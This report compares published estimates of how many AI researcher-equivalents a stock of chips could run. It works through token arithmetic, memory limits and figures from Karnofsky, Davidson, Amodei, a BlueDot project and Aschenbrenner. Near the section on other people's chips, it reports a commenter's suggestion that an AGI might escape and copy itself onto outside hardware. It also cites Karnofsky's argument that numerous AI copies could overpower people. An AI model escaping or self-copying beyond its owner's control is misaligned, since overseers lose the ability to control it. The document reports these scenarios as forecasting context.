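# How many AI researchers a stock of chips could run: the published estimates compared

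## How a number of chips becomes a number of researchers

Companies such as OpenAI and Google train their AI models on large stocks of specialised chips, and they run the finished models on the same kind of hardware. A finished model is a file of numbers. Its owner can load that file onto as many chips as it has, and each group of chips can serve many sessions at once, so a single model can do many people's work at the same time. Since about 2022 forecasters have tried to say how many people's. Much of their interest comes from one possible use of the copies, which is to do AI research itself. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), the leading AI companies together employ something like 10,000 people, and fewer than that do research. A few thousand AI researchers of similar skill would be a useful addition to such a workforce. Several million would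 swamp it. The published counts run from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions, and most of them come out of the same short calculation:

Population = (chips × research share × tokens per second per chip) ÷ human token rate

The research share is the fraction of chips used to run AI researchers rather than to train new models, run experiments or serve customers. Forecasters then adjust the result for working hours and quality of work, some more carefully than others.

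### From chips to tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The model produces all its output in tokens, including its intermediate reasoning and the commands it sends to other software, so forecasters use tokens as a common measure of work.

A chip produces each token by running the text so far through the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. This takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Each of these operations is a FLOP, so the rule of thumb is 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule then applies only to these active parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 billion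 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

Forecasters usually measure chip supply in H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. They normally convert other chips by arithmetic speed. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the H100's peak speed as 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's use at about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

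No real workload reaches the peak. Utilisation is the share of it that a workload does achieve, and Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for running models. So:

Tokens per second per chip = (peak FLOP per second × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Nobody has measured how many tokens a human researcher "produces", so this last figure is a convention. Epoch AI starts from a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, which gives about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, or a little over 8 a second.

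In this invented example, 1,000 H100e all run AI researchers, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. (The results here, and any below marked "own calculation", do not come from a source.) Each token takes 200 billion FLOP. At 10% utilisation, a chip delivers 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 500 tokens per second, so the 1,000 chips together produce 500,000 tokens per second. If a human works at 10 tokens per second, the chips match 50,000 humans while both are working.

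On these assumptions, a thousand chips would match 50,000 people. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 1,700 times as large, so it would have matched 85 million.

### When memory sets the limit

The calculation so far accounts only for a chip's arithmetic speed, but a chip generating text spends much of its time reading from memory. For each new token, it must read the model's parameters and the KV cache, the stored record of the text a copy is working with. Each copy needs its own cache, which grows with the text. Memory capacity therefore limits how many copies fit on the chip, and memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory) limits how quickly they can write. Bandwidth matters less for reading a long document, because the chip can process many tokens in one pass over the parameters.

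The invented example can also be calculated from the chip's memory and bandwidth. Dean gives the H100 about 90 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes per second. Stored at 4 bits each, 100 billion parameters take up 50 gigabytes, which leaves 40 for caches. This assumes that all of the model's parameters are active and that the model sits on one chip, though real systems usually spread a model over several. With the memory full, the chip can read all of it 40 times a second, and each reading gives every copy one new token. If each cache takes 3.2 gigabytes, an average of 12.5 copies fit on a chip and together they produce 500 tokens per second, the same figure as the calculation from arithmetic speed at 10% utilisation. If the copies work with longer texts and each cache takes 10 gigabytes, only four fit. Output then falls to 160 tokens per second, and the result falls from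 50,000 humans to 16,000, even though the chips' arithmetic speed is unchanged.

So an assumption about utilisation is often an implicit assumption about memory. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note to its 2025 estimate that its method would represent the effect of long texts as lower utilisation, and that a more sophisticated approach would model the stock of memory bandwidth directly.

Dean takes that approach, which requires a second unit, the H100 measured by bandwidth. The two units can give different counts for the same chip. He expects the leading company to design its own chip for running models by 2027, and he counts each of these chips as 100 H100s by arithmetic speed and 200 by bandwidth.

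A calculation based only on the chips' memory can also go wrong. In Dean's worked example, 1,000 of these future chips run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each writing 45 tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that output needs about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, four times the chips' 16-bit peak (own calculation). The chips might do 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, but even then they would need almost full utilisation. The lower of the memory and arithmetic limits determines how many copies can run, and here that looks to be the arithmetic limit.

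The two measures have grown at different rates across the chips that companies have bought. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity of all AI chips sold so far to run agents, meaning models that work through long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. According to a Russian news report on the study, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the agent workload comes with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. In Li's model, one Nvidia GB300 can do as much of this work as eight H200s, a much bigger lead than it has in arithmetic. These capacities are modelled, and in a test with an actual AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput.

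The number of researchers depends heavily on the length of text assumed for each copy, and the published estimates differ on it. Dean's example assumes 20,000 tokens per copy, less than a tenth of the figure in Li's workload.

### Copies, speed and hours

Headlines about "millions of AI workers" can refer to at least three different numbers. In the invented example, with 3.2 gigabytes of cache per copy, these numbers are as follows.

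The chips run 12,500 concurrent copies, each working on its own task. Each copy writes 40 tokens per second, four times the human rate, so adjusting for speed raises the count to 50,000. A copy that runs all week works 168 hours, 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40, which brings the total to the equivalent of 210,000 full-time workers. The same chips can therefore be accurately reported as running 12,500 or 210,000 researchers, depending on whether the count adjusts for speed and hours.

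The 210,000 are not yet researcher-equivalents, because the calculation has not allowed for the quality of the model's work. If the model needs five tokens for every one that the human rate allows, because it has to go back over its mistakes, the chips do the work of 42,000 researchers.

The number of copies is the least informative of these figures, because the operator can largely choose it. Dean's 1,000 future chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second if each copy gets a much larger share of the hardware. The faster arrangement runs 440 times fewer copies and produces about 15 times fewer tokens in total (own calculation), but it might still suit research in which each step has to wait for the last. A count of agents per chip therefore means little without a stated speed. According to NVIDIA, the benchmark AA-AgentPerf, from the testing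 firm Artificial Analysis, counts how many coding agents a system can support while meeting a set token speed and a set delay before the first token.

The adjustment for working hours is the simplest, but it is easy to apply twice. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session and equate 1.9 billion agents with the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees. This gives the factor of 4.2, which, as they point out, leaves out speed and quality. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate divides a full day's token output by the tokens of an eight-hour human day, so it already includes a factor of three. Multiplying its result by 4.2 would count the nights twice. The remaining adjustment, for weekends, is a factor of 1.4 (own calculation).

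The factor also assumes that the copy always has work to do. An AI researcher that has to wait until morning for an experiment's result gains little from running all night.

Quality is much harder to account for. One approach is to count the tokens a model spends on a task that takes a person a known time. Epoch AI does this with software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for an hour of human work. That is 800,000 to 8 million for a working day, compared with the 240,000 per day that thinking speed suggests. The ratio varies with the task, and for translation GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would imply. People can also do many tasks that current models cannot, however many tokens the models spend. The formula still gives a number for those tasks, even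 though no exchange rate between tokens and human work exists for them.

### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from the invented example's 50,000 speed-weighted copies and changes one input in each row to a value that forecasters have used. The results are this report's calculations, before any adjustment for hours.

| Input changed | Source of the new value | Speed-weighted copies |
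|---|---|---|
| None | | 50,000 |
| Research share from 100% to 6% | Dean, for 2027 | 3,000 |
| Active parameters from 100 billion to 50 billion or 300 billion | Epoch AI, for GPT-5 | 100,000 or 16,700 |
| Active parameters from 100 billion to 10 trillion | Dean, for early 2027 | 500 |
| Utilisation from 10% to 5% or 30% | Epoch AI | 25,000 or 150,000 |
| Human token rate from 10 to 8.3 per second | Epoch AI, from thinking speed | 60,000 |
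| Human token rate from 10 to 278 per second | Epoch AI, upper end from METR's tasks | 1,800 |

Of the inputs that vary meaningfully, utilisation changes the estimated number of researchers least. Model size can change it a hundredfold. The token rate can change it about thirtyfold, depending on whether human work is measured by the words a person thinks or by the tokens GPT-5 needs to do the same job. The GPT-5 rate already adjusts for quality, so a forecaster who adds another adjustment would count quality twice.

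The inputs also depend on one another, which a table like this doesn't show. With the least favourable value in every row, the 1,000 chips support the equivalent of about half a person. But that combines a 10-trillion-parameter model with GPT-5's token use, and a model that large would presumably waste fewer tokens.

Some older estimates divide the available computing power by that of a human brain, instead of counting tokens. Epoch AI uses 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, which would give 100 workers in the invented example. At 10 tokens per second, producing a human's worth of text takes only 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, 500 times less than the brain figure. The choice between the two methods can therefore affect the result more than the number of chips does.

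The published estimates make these choices differently. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky wrote of several hundred million copies running for about a year each, and Tom Davidson later estimated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) gives perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Dean's summary for *AI 2027* gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, though his table gives 300,000 to 600,000. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers for OpenAI, and a year later Li and Bye expected the chips of the next two years to support tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Takeoff models use counts like these to estimate the speed of research.

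## Estimates from the size of the training cluster, 2022 to 2024

The earliest counts of AI workers started from training runs. A company that has just trained a model still has the chips it used, and it can switch them over to running copies of the result. An outsider who can estimate how much arithmetic the training took, and how long it lasted, can therefore work out a number of copies without knowing how many chips the company owns:

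Copies = (training FLOP ÷ seconds of training) ÷ (FLOP per token × human token rate)

The counts are large because training a leading model takes far more hardware than running one. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* compares the tens of thousands of GPUs (chips such as the H100) used for training with the few dozen needed for each running instance.

The rule assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training one. Dividing the training arithmetic by the training time gives the speed the chips achieved in training, so the formula needs no separate term for utilisation. But chips are usually less efficient at running a model, because memory slows them down more when generating text than when training. The rule therefore overstates the count unless the operator can fit enough copies on each chip to make up for this.

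### Several hundred million copies for a year

Holden Karnofsky applied the rule in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems could overpower people without being cleverer than them, because there could be so many AI systems. He adapted his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts the computing power that human-level AI will need. He assumed 10^30 FLOP to train the first system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can do remotely, and 10^14 FLOP per second to run it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. So whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky put that at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's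 working-age population.

Karnofsky divides a total amount of computing, whereas the formula above divides a computing speed. His "several hundred million" is therefore a number of copy-years, and the year is his choice of unit. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same cluster could run 1.2 billion copies at once (own calculation). People often compare his figure with counts of concurrent copies, which understates how many copies the cluster could run at once by a factor of three or four.

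The result depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky says his figure for the computing needed to run a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times her central estimate of the computing available in 2036. Combining her figure for running a copy with his training figure lowers the result to about 30 million copy-years (own calculation). He adds that using her central assumptions throughout would give a higher result than his, presumably because the system would then take much more computing to train. Oddly, under this approach, the harder human-level AI is to train, the more copies of it there are on the first day.

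### 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule in 2023 to a model that already existed. The calculation is in a footnote to *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He takes an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 and assumes that it lasted four months. With 115 days, the steps are:

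- Speed of the cluster: 3 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (115 × 86,400 seconds) = 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
- Cost of a token: about 10^12 FLOP.
- Output of the cluster: 3 × 10^18 ÷ 10^12 = 3 million tokens per second.
- Copies at 10 tokens per second each: 300,000.

OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred the compute needed to run the model per token from the Chinchilla scaling rule, a finding that a fixed amount of training compute is best used with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as running the model, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust each parameter. Under the rule, 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute corresponds to a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. Running this model takes 2 × 500 billion = 10^12 FLOP per token.

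Davidson points out that the cluster could not store 300,000 separate copies of the model, but that many tasks can share one stored copy. His calculation leaves out the KV cache each task needs. About 10,000 H100e at 30% utilisation provide 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so he is assuming about 30 running copies per H100e (own calculation). Whether their KV caches would fit in memory depends on how much text each copy is working with.

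The figure of 300,000 refers to copies of GPT-4 writing at a chosen speed, and Davidson did not claim that they could do research. He calls an AI "expert-human level" if it produces as much useful output per token it processes as a human expert does in 0.1 seconds of thought. By that definition, such an AI running at ten tokens per second equals one expert. For the calculation that interested him, he supposed that a later model, GPT-6, would reach this level.

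The count rises with each generation. Davidson assumes that GPT-5 has ten times GPT-4's parameters and ten times its training text, and that GPT-6 repeats the step. Training then takes 100 times as much computing. If it has to finish in the same number of months, the cluster must be 100 times as fast. Each token costs only ten times as much to produce, because that cost depends on the parameters and not on the text. So the number of copies goes up tenfold, from hundreds of thousands for GPT-4 to millions for GPT-5 and tens of millions for GPT-6. OpenAI's research workforce would grow from hundreds of people to tens of millions of AI researchers, a factor of 100,000. Davidson notes that the company could also have 1 million researchers thinking ten times as fast as a person, or 100,000 thinking 100 times as fast. (His separate report on takeoff speeds models what such a workforce would do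 to the pace of progress.)

GPT-4's training cluster processed 10 trillion tokens in 115 days, or about a million a second. Running the model takes a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so the same cluster can produce 3 million tokens a second (own calculation). The number of parameters cancels out, so for a training run of a given duration, the number of copies depends only on the amount of training text and the human token rate. Davidson's estimate of the number of copies grows tenfold per generation because he expects the training text to grow tenfold. If developers run short of text, the number of copies will grow more slowly.

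Davidson's assumption about model size has not held. He assumed a rate of scaling that would have given GPT-5 5 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-5 OpenAI released in 2025 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4. On its own, this error makes his count for GPT-5 too low.

### Millions of instances, each faster than a person

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by the ability to run millions of instances of it on the hardware used to train it. He says that this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each instance works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it may have to wait for slower software or for the physical world. He calls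 the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei does not show a calculation for his figure of millions. In a footnote, he bases his speed estimate on AI systems in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models reduce this speed and better chips increase it, and he thought the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

The speed advantage depends on what the human is doing, so multiplying the two figures to get hundreds of millions of human-equivalents is unreliable. A page of 500 words in 20 seconds is about 33 tokens per second. That is nearly 30 times as fast as someone typing 52 words a minute, but only about three times as fast as Davidson's human, who thinks at ten tokens per second (own calculation). On Davidson's convention, 3 million of Amodei's instances would be equivalent to about 10 million people.

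In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the definition and asked readers to imagine "say, 50 million people" more capable than any Nobel laureate. He used the number in a thought experiment about what should worry a national security adviser. He doesn't derive it, so it adds no evidence for the earlier "millions".

### Five methods applied to one training run

In November 2024, a project for BlueDot Impact's course on AI safety collected Davidson's and Amodei's figures, along with Leopold Aschenbrenner's 100 million, and tried five methods of its own. It aimed to estimate how many artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do virtually anything a human professional can, would exist just after the first one. The project argued that this number matters most if progress then stalls at about human level, because the population would depend on hardware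 already in place.

The estimates all divide the available computing power by the amount needed to run one AI worker. To compare them, suppose a company trains an AGI over 100 days with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a figure from Epoch AI's projections for the largest training run possible before 2030. The cluster then delivers 2.31 × 10^22 FLOP per second.

The writers tried four human token rates in the methods that count tokens. The highest is 13.33 tokens per second, which they attribute to Davidson. He has spoken of ten words per second, but his footnote gives ten tokens per second. The other rates are 5.28 for reading speed, 1.66 for Aschenbrenner's estimate of inner monologue, and 1.16 for typing speed. The choice of rate alone can change a result by a factor of 11. The figures below use 13.33 unless otherwise noted.

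The lowest count comes from assuming a fixed ratio between the computing needed for the whole training run and for one token. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the ratio is about 900 billion to one. If that ratio holds for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, each token takes 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the cluster matches 7,800 people. At typing speed it matches 90,000. With GPT-4's ratio the count is 52,000, or 518,000 if GPT-4 uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token.

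The writers called this their least appealing method. It is weaker than they suggest, because it assumes a model that no developer would build. The ratio is three times the number of training tokens, since parameters cancel out as they do in Davidson's calculation. Holding it at GPT-3's level means that a model of about 2030 would be trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, and all the extra computing would go into increasing its size to 10^17 parameters (own calculation).

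At the other end, the writers assumed, as Aschenbrenner does, that the cost of a token stays flat as models improve. They estimated the present-day population from ChatGPT's traffic. With 26 million daily users, 15 queries each and 2,000 tokens per answer, it produces about 9 million tokens per second, or the output of 675,000 people. They then scaled this population in proportion to training compute. Their table gives 125 million for 2027 and 6.1 billion for 2030, when the projected training run is 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would give 6.4 billion (own calculation). The starting estimate is shaky because traffic measures what customers asked for rather than what the hardware could have produced.

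The brain method divides the cluster's speed by the arithmetic speed a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, without using token counts. To estimate the speed needed, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, assuming the right software, which may be very hard to create. Using this figure gives 23 million people.

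The wiki entry *Joe Carlsmith* quotes a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten that gives his range of uncertainty as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, which includes Karnofsky's 10^14. Across that range, the same cluster matches between 230,000 and 2.3 billion people (own calculation).

Using a brain figure to count copies of a language model has a more basic problem. Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough for some possible program, and a real model need not use that amount. On Davidson's figures, GPT-4 uses 10^13 FLOP per second when it runs at ten tokens per second. If a worker is assumed to need 10^15 FLOP per second, GPT-4's cluster would have matched 3,000 people instead of 300,000 (own calculation). GPT-4's copies might be counted as worth less because they could not do an expert's job, but even a future model that could do the job would not have to use 10^15 FLOP per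 second.

The project's chip method combines Epoch AI's projection that a leading company could have 102 million H100e in 2030 with an estimate that one H100 running GPT-4 produces 256 tokens per second. That estimate accounts for memory bandwidth, which the other methods ignore. A model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would have about 100 times its parameters, so the writers cut the output to 2.56 tokens per second per chip. The whole stock then produces 261 million tokens per second, which matches 19.6 million people, or 225 million at typing speed. If better memory let future chips reach 50% of their theoretical output instead of 15%, the range would be 65 million to 750 million. The writers were unsure whether output falls in proportion to the number of parameters.

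Finally, they drop the assumption that a token from the model is worth as much as a token from a person. They define capability per token so that a model at 0.001 needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a human to do the same work. They consider values from 1 down to 0.0001 reasonable and apply them to the results of the other methods. (Their formula mistakenly divides by capability per token, but their table correctly multiplies by it.) At 0.001, the chip method's estimate falls from 19.6 million to 19,600.

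The table applies these estimates to the same training run and adds Davidson's scaling rule for comparison. The middle column and the Davidson, flat-cost and last rows are this report's own calculations.

| Method | FLOP per second to match one person | People matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio, from GPT-3 | 3 × 10^18 | 7,800 |
| Chip capabilities | 1.2 × 10^15 | 19.6 million |
| Davidson's scaling rule | 1.1 × 10^15 | 21 million |
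| Human brain | 10^15 | 23 million |
| Flat cost per token | 3.6 × 10^12 | 6.4 billion |
| Chip capabilities, with 0.001 capability per token | 1.2 × 10^18 | 19,600 |

The fixed-ratio and flat-cost results use the same training run and the same human token rate. They differ by a factor of about 800,000 only because they assume different amounts of compute per token.

The agreement of three results at about 20 million does little to confirm that number. Davidson's rule and the chip method are nearly the same calculation, because both assume that the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. The brain-based result matches them by coincidence. Under Davidson's rule, the compute needed to run a copy rises with the size of the model, and it happens to reach the brain figure of 10^15 FLOP per second at 2 × 10^29 FLOP of training compute. For a larger training run, it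 would exceed that figure.

Real models have so far been closer to the assumption that compute per token stays flat. That assumption implies about 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is what a model with 135 billion active parameters needs (own calculation). That size is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. It is unclear whether a model could stay that small after a training run almost 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

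The writers concluded that the initial population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving figures in the upper part of that range. They also averaged every figure in their tables, which gave 2.8 billion, or 61 million after they removed the ten highest and ten lowest. Neither average means much, because the tables cover a decade of different training runs and rest on assumptions that contradict one another. The writers then multiplied the 61 million by 3 for round-the-clock work, by 4 for several competing AGI projects and by 2 for a company that stops training altogether. This gave 1.5 billion, which is no better founded than the 61 million.

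### Other people's chips

One commenter on the project objected to the training-cluster rule, arguing that AGIs would be running on most of the world's chips soon after the first AGI. The size of the cluster that trained the first one would then be a poor guide to their number. The model might leak onto the internet, or escape and copy itself. Even without a leak or escape, a company whose AGI can do any remote job could earn revenue directly from rented computing, so it would keep renting more.

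The writers had anticipated part of this. They argued that rival companies would compete for the available chips, and that a government with an AGI would not let it run on outside hardware. The commenter thought the point about competition failed, because an ordinary customer cannot outbid a company that gets a skilled worker out of every few chips it rents. If two companies had AGI, they would bid against each other, and the cloud provider's chips would run AGIs whichever company won. The commenter conceded that secrecy could keep an AGI on its owner's hardware, but probably for no more than a few months, unless the owner used that time to do something decisive. The writers did not answer in the comments.

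The commenter seems to be right about the economics. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2022, when he called his estimate of several hundred million copies a starting point and expected the copies to earn money for more hardware, perhaps enough to run billions. The rule can give too low a figure even without rented chips. GPT-4's cluster was about 10,000 H100e by Davidson's numbers, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. Much of that is later growth, but a company can keep running a model while its fleet expands.

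The cluster rule can also overestimate the number of AI researchers, because it assumes a research share of 100%, which would leave them no chips for testing their ideas. The rule is best read as an estimate of how many copies a developer could run on the day training ends if it used the training cluster for nothing else.

### Tokens after reasoning models

Davidson's definition, in which one token counts as 0.1 seconds of expert thought, suited chatbots that answered straight away. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Such a model can solve problems that would otherwise need a bigger model, but it uses many more tokens.

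Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes a tradeoff between the computing used to train a model and the computing used to run it. A model trained with less computing can reach the same performance if it uses more when it runs, either on long chains of reasoning or on many attempts with a check to pick the best. Roughly, each order of magnitude saved in training takes one more in running, though this figure is very uncertain and any given method works only over a limited range. Developers can also reduce the computing needed to run a model by using more in training, either by training a small model for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends or by teaching it from a larger model's output.

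The trade affects the training-cluster rule in two ways. Suppose a developer reaches human-level ability with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the running compute. A cluster a tenth of the size can then do the training in the same number of days, and each worker needs ten times as much compute to run, so the initial population is 100 times smaller (own calculation). The BlueDot writers noticed that reasoning could have this kind of effect, bringing the first AGI sooner but leaving fewer copies of it. Training a small model for longer has the opposite effect and can raise the count by the same factor.

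On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, compared with 36,000 at Davidson's rate of ten tokens per second. That puts its capability per token between about 0.04 and 0.4, far above the 0.0001 at the bottom of the BlueDot range. Although GPT-5 uses more tokens than Davidson's rate implies, each one takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate, less than the trillion that Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

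Multiplying these ranges together suggests that matching one person would take between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second (own calculation). Davidson's figure of 10^13 is inside the range, and the brain figure of 10^15 is above it. For software tasks that GPT-5 can do, his estimate of the compute per worker has proved more accurate than either of the assumptions he based it on. The range is still 60-fold wide, so the cluster that he estimated could run 300,000 workers would match between 18,000 and 1.1 million people.

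## Situational Awareness: 100 million human-equivalents

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave his figure of 100 million in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027, and wanted to show how many such researchers that year's chips could run. His whole calculation is in a footnote. It starts from the rent of a chip and the price of a token, rather than from a training run as Karnofsky and Davidson did. Dividing the rent by the token price gives tokens per chip, so he didn't have to guess the model's size, the utilisation or the memory.

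### The arithmetic

His inputs are:

- Chips: "10s of millions" of A100-equivalents in 2027. The A100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H100, and he counts one H100 as two or three of them.
- Rent: about $1 per A100 per hour.
- Price of a token: about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, or $30 per million, for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.
- Human rate: 100 tokens per minute, which is 6,000 per hour or about 1.7 per second.

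He never settles on a number of chips, but his next figure, a trillion tokens per hour, needs about 30 million. With that number, the steps are:

- Output of a chip: $1 ÷ $30 per million tokens = 33,000 tokens per hour.
- Output of the fleet: 30 million × 33,000 = 1 trillion tokens per hour.
- People matched by the whole fleet: 1 trillion ÷ 6,000 = 167 million.
- People matched by half of it: 83 million.

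Aschenbrenner gets 100 million by rounding 167 million up to 200 million and halving it. Without the rounding, half would be about 83 million. His vagueness about the number of chips affects the result more. Using half the fleet, 10 million A100s would give 28 million human-equivalents, and 50 million A100s would give 139 million (own calculation).

The 100 million therefore run on half of the chips. He reserves the other half for experiments, which leaves nothing for paying customers. His research share is 50%, while Dean assumes 6% for 2027. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives a very rough guess that AI companies use about 60% of their computing to serve customers. If they kept doing so and used half of the rest to run AI researchers, the count would be 33 million (own calculation).

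Aschenbrenner also doesn't say in the footnote whose chips these are. He compares the result with the few hundred researchers at one leading company, so he presumably means one company's fleet. Thirty million A100s are 10 million to 15 million H100e. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he expects the world's chipmakers to ship 5 million to 10 million H100e in 2024 and tens of millions in 2026, so by his forecast one company could own that many. OpenAI had far fewer at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million.

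The estimate of 100 million is the number of human-equivalents working at the same time. Because the copies never stop, 100 million of them work as many hours as 420 million full-time employees (own calculation).

Estimating output from prices understates what the chips produced, unless OpenAI was selling at a loss, because a price has to cover idle chips, staff and profit as well as the chips in use. The estimate of 33,000 tokens per hour is about 9 per second for an A100, or 19 to 28 per H100e, while Davidson's figures for GPT-4 imply about 300. Aschenbrenner also assumes a much lower token rate for a person, which offsets most of this difference. He ends up with 11 to 17 people per H100e, compared with Davidson's 30 (own calculation).

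### Why he expects a flat price

GPT-4 Turbo could not do an AI researcher's job, so the calculation works only if a model that can do it costs about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo. Aschenbrenner gives two reasons for thinking it will.

According to *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the series, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 at launch. GPT-4, a far better model, launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Prices for models at GPT-4's level then fell by a factor of four to six within about a year.

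His other reason starts from the Chinchilla rule, under which a model's size, and so the compute needed per token, grows with the square root of training compute. Better algorithms also improve each generation by giving the same performance with less compute. He multiplies training compute by this efficiency gain and calls the result effective compute. If algorithms supply half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and reduce the compute needed to run a model as much as the compute needed to train it, they cancel out the effect of larger models on compute per token.

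Situational Awareness gives a best guess for 2027 of about five orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, with about two of them coming from algorithms. If compute per token grows with the square root of effective compute, it would rise about 320-fold before algorithmic gains. Those gains cut the increase by a factor of 100, so a token would need about three times as much compute as it did with GPT-4 (own calculation). For an estimate this rough, that is close enough to flat.

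The factor of 100 doesn't follow from the same Chinchilla rule, though, because training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. An algorithm that cuts the compute needed to train an equally good model by a factor of 100 would make the model only about ten times smaller. The cost of a token would then rise about 32-fold, and half the fleet would match fewer than 3 million people (own calculation). Aschenbrenner concedes that savings in training do not always carry over to running the model, but adds that developers find many savings that apply only to running it. These would have to supply most of the missing factor to keep the price of a token flat, as his conclusion requires. GPT-4's price suggests that something did make up the difference.

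He also treats a constant dollar price as a constant amount of chip time. Elsewhere in the series, he assumes that computing per dollar improves by about 35% a year. At that rate, an hour of A100-equivalent time would cost about $0.41 after three years. A price of $30 per million tokens would then buy 2.5 times as much chip time per token, so the fleet would produce only about 40% as many tokens as he calculates. This correction alone reduces the 83 million to 34 million (own calculation).

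### What prices did next

Evidence on two kinds of price has accumulated since 2024, and people often confuse them. One is the price of a fixed capability, such as the cost of achieving a given exam score with the cheapest model that can do so. The other is the price of the newest model, meaning the best one available. The estimate of 100 million human-equivalents depends on the price of the newest model, because the first model able to do research will be new when it arrives.

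*The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman used five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and at each date took the cheapest model that reached a given score. They accounted for both the number of tokens each model used and the price per token, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. A score of 81% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

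The decline is steepest when a level of performance is new, averaging 66% per quarter, and slows to 32% after two years. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. They also warn that developers may train models specifically to do well on the tests, and that a good score is not the same as useful work. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower fall of five- to tenfold per year, and pointed out that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

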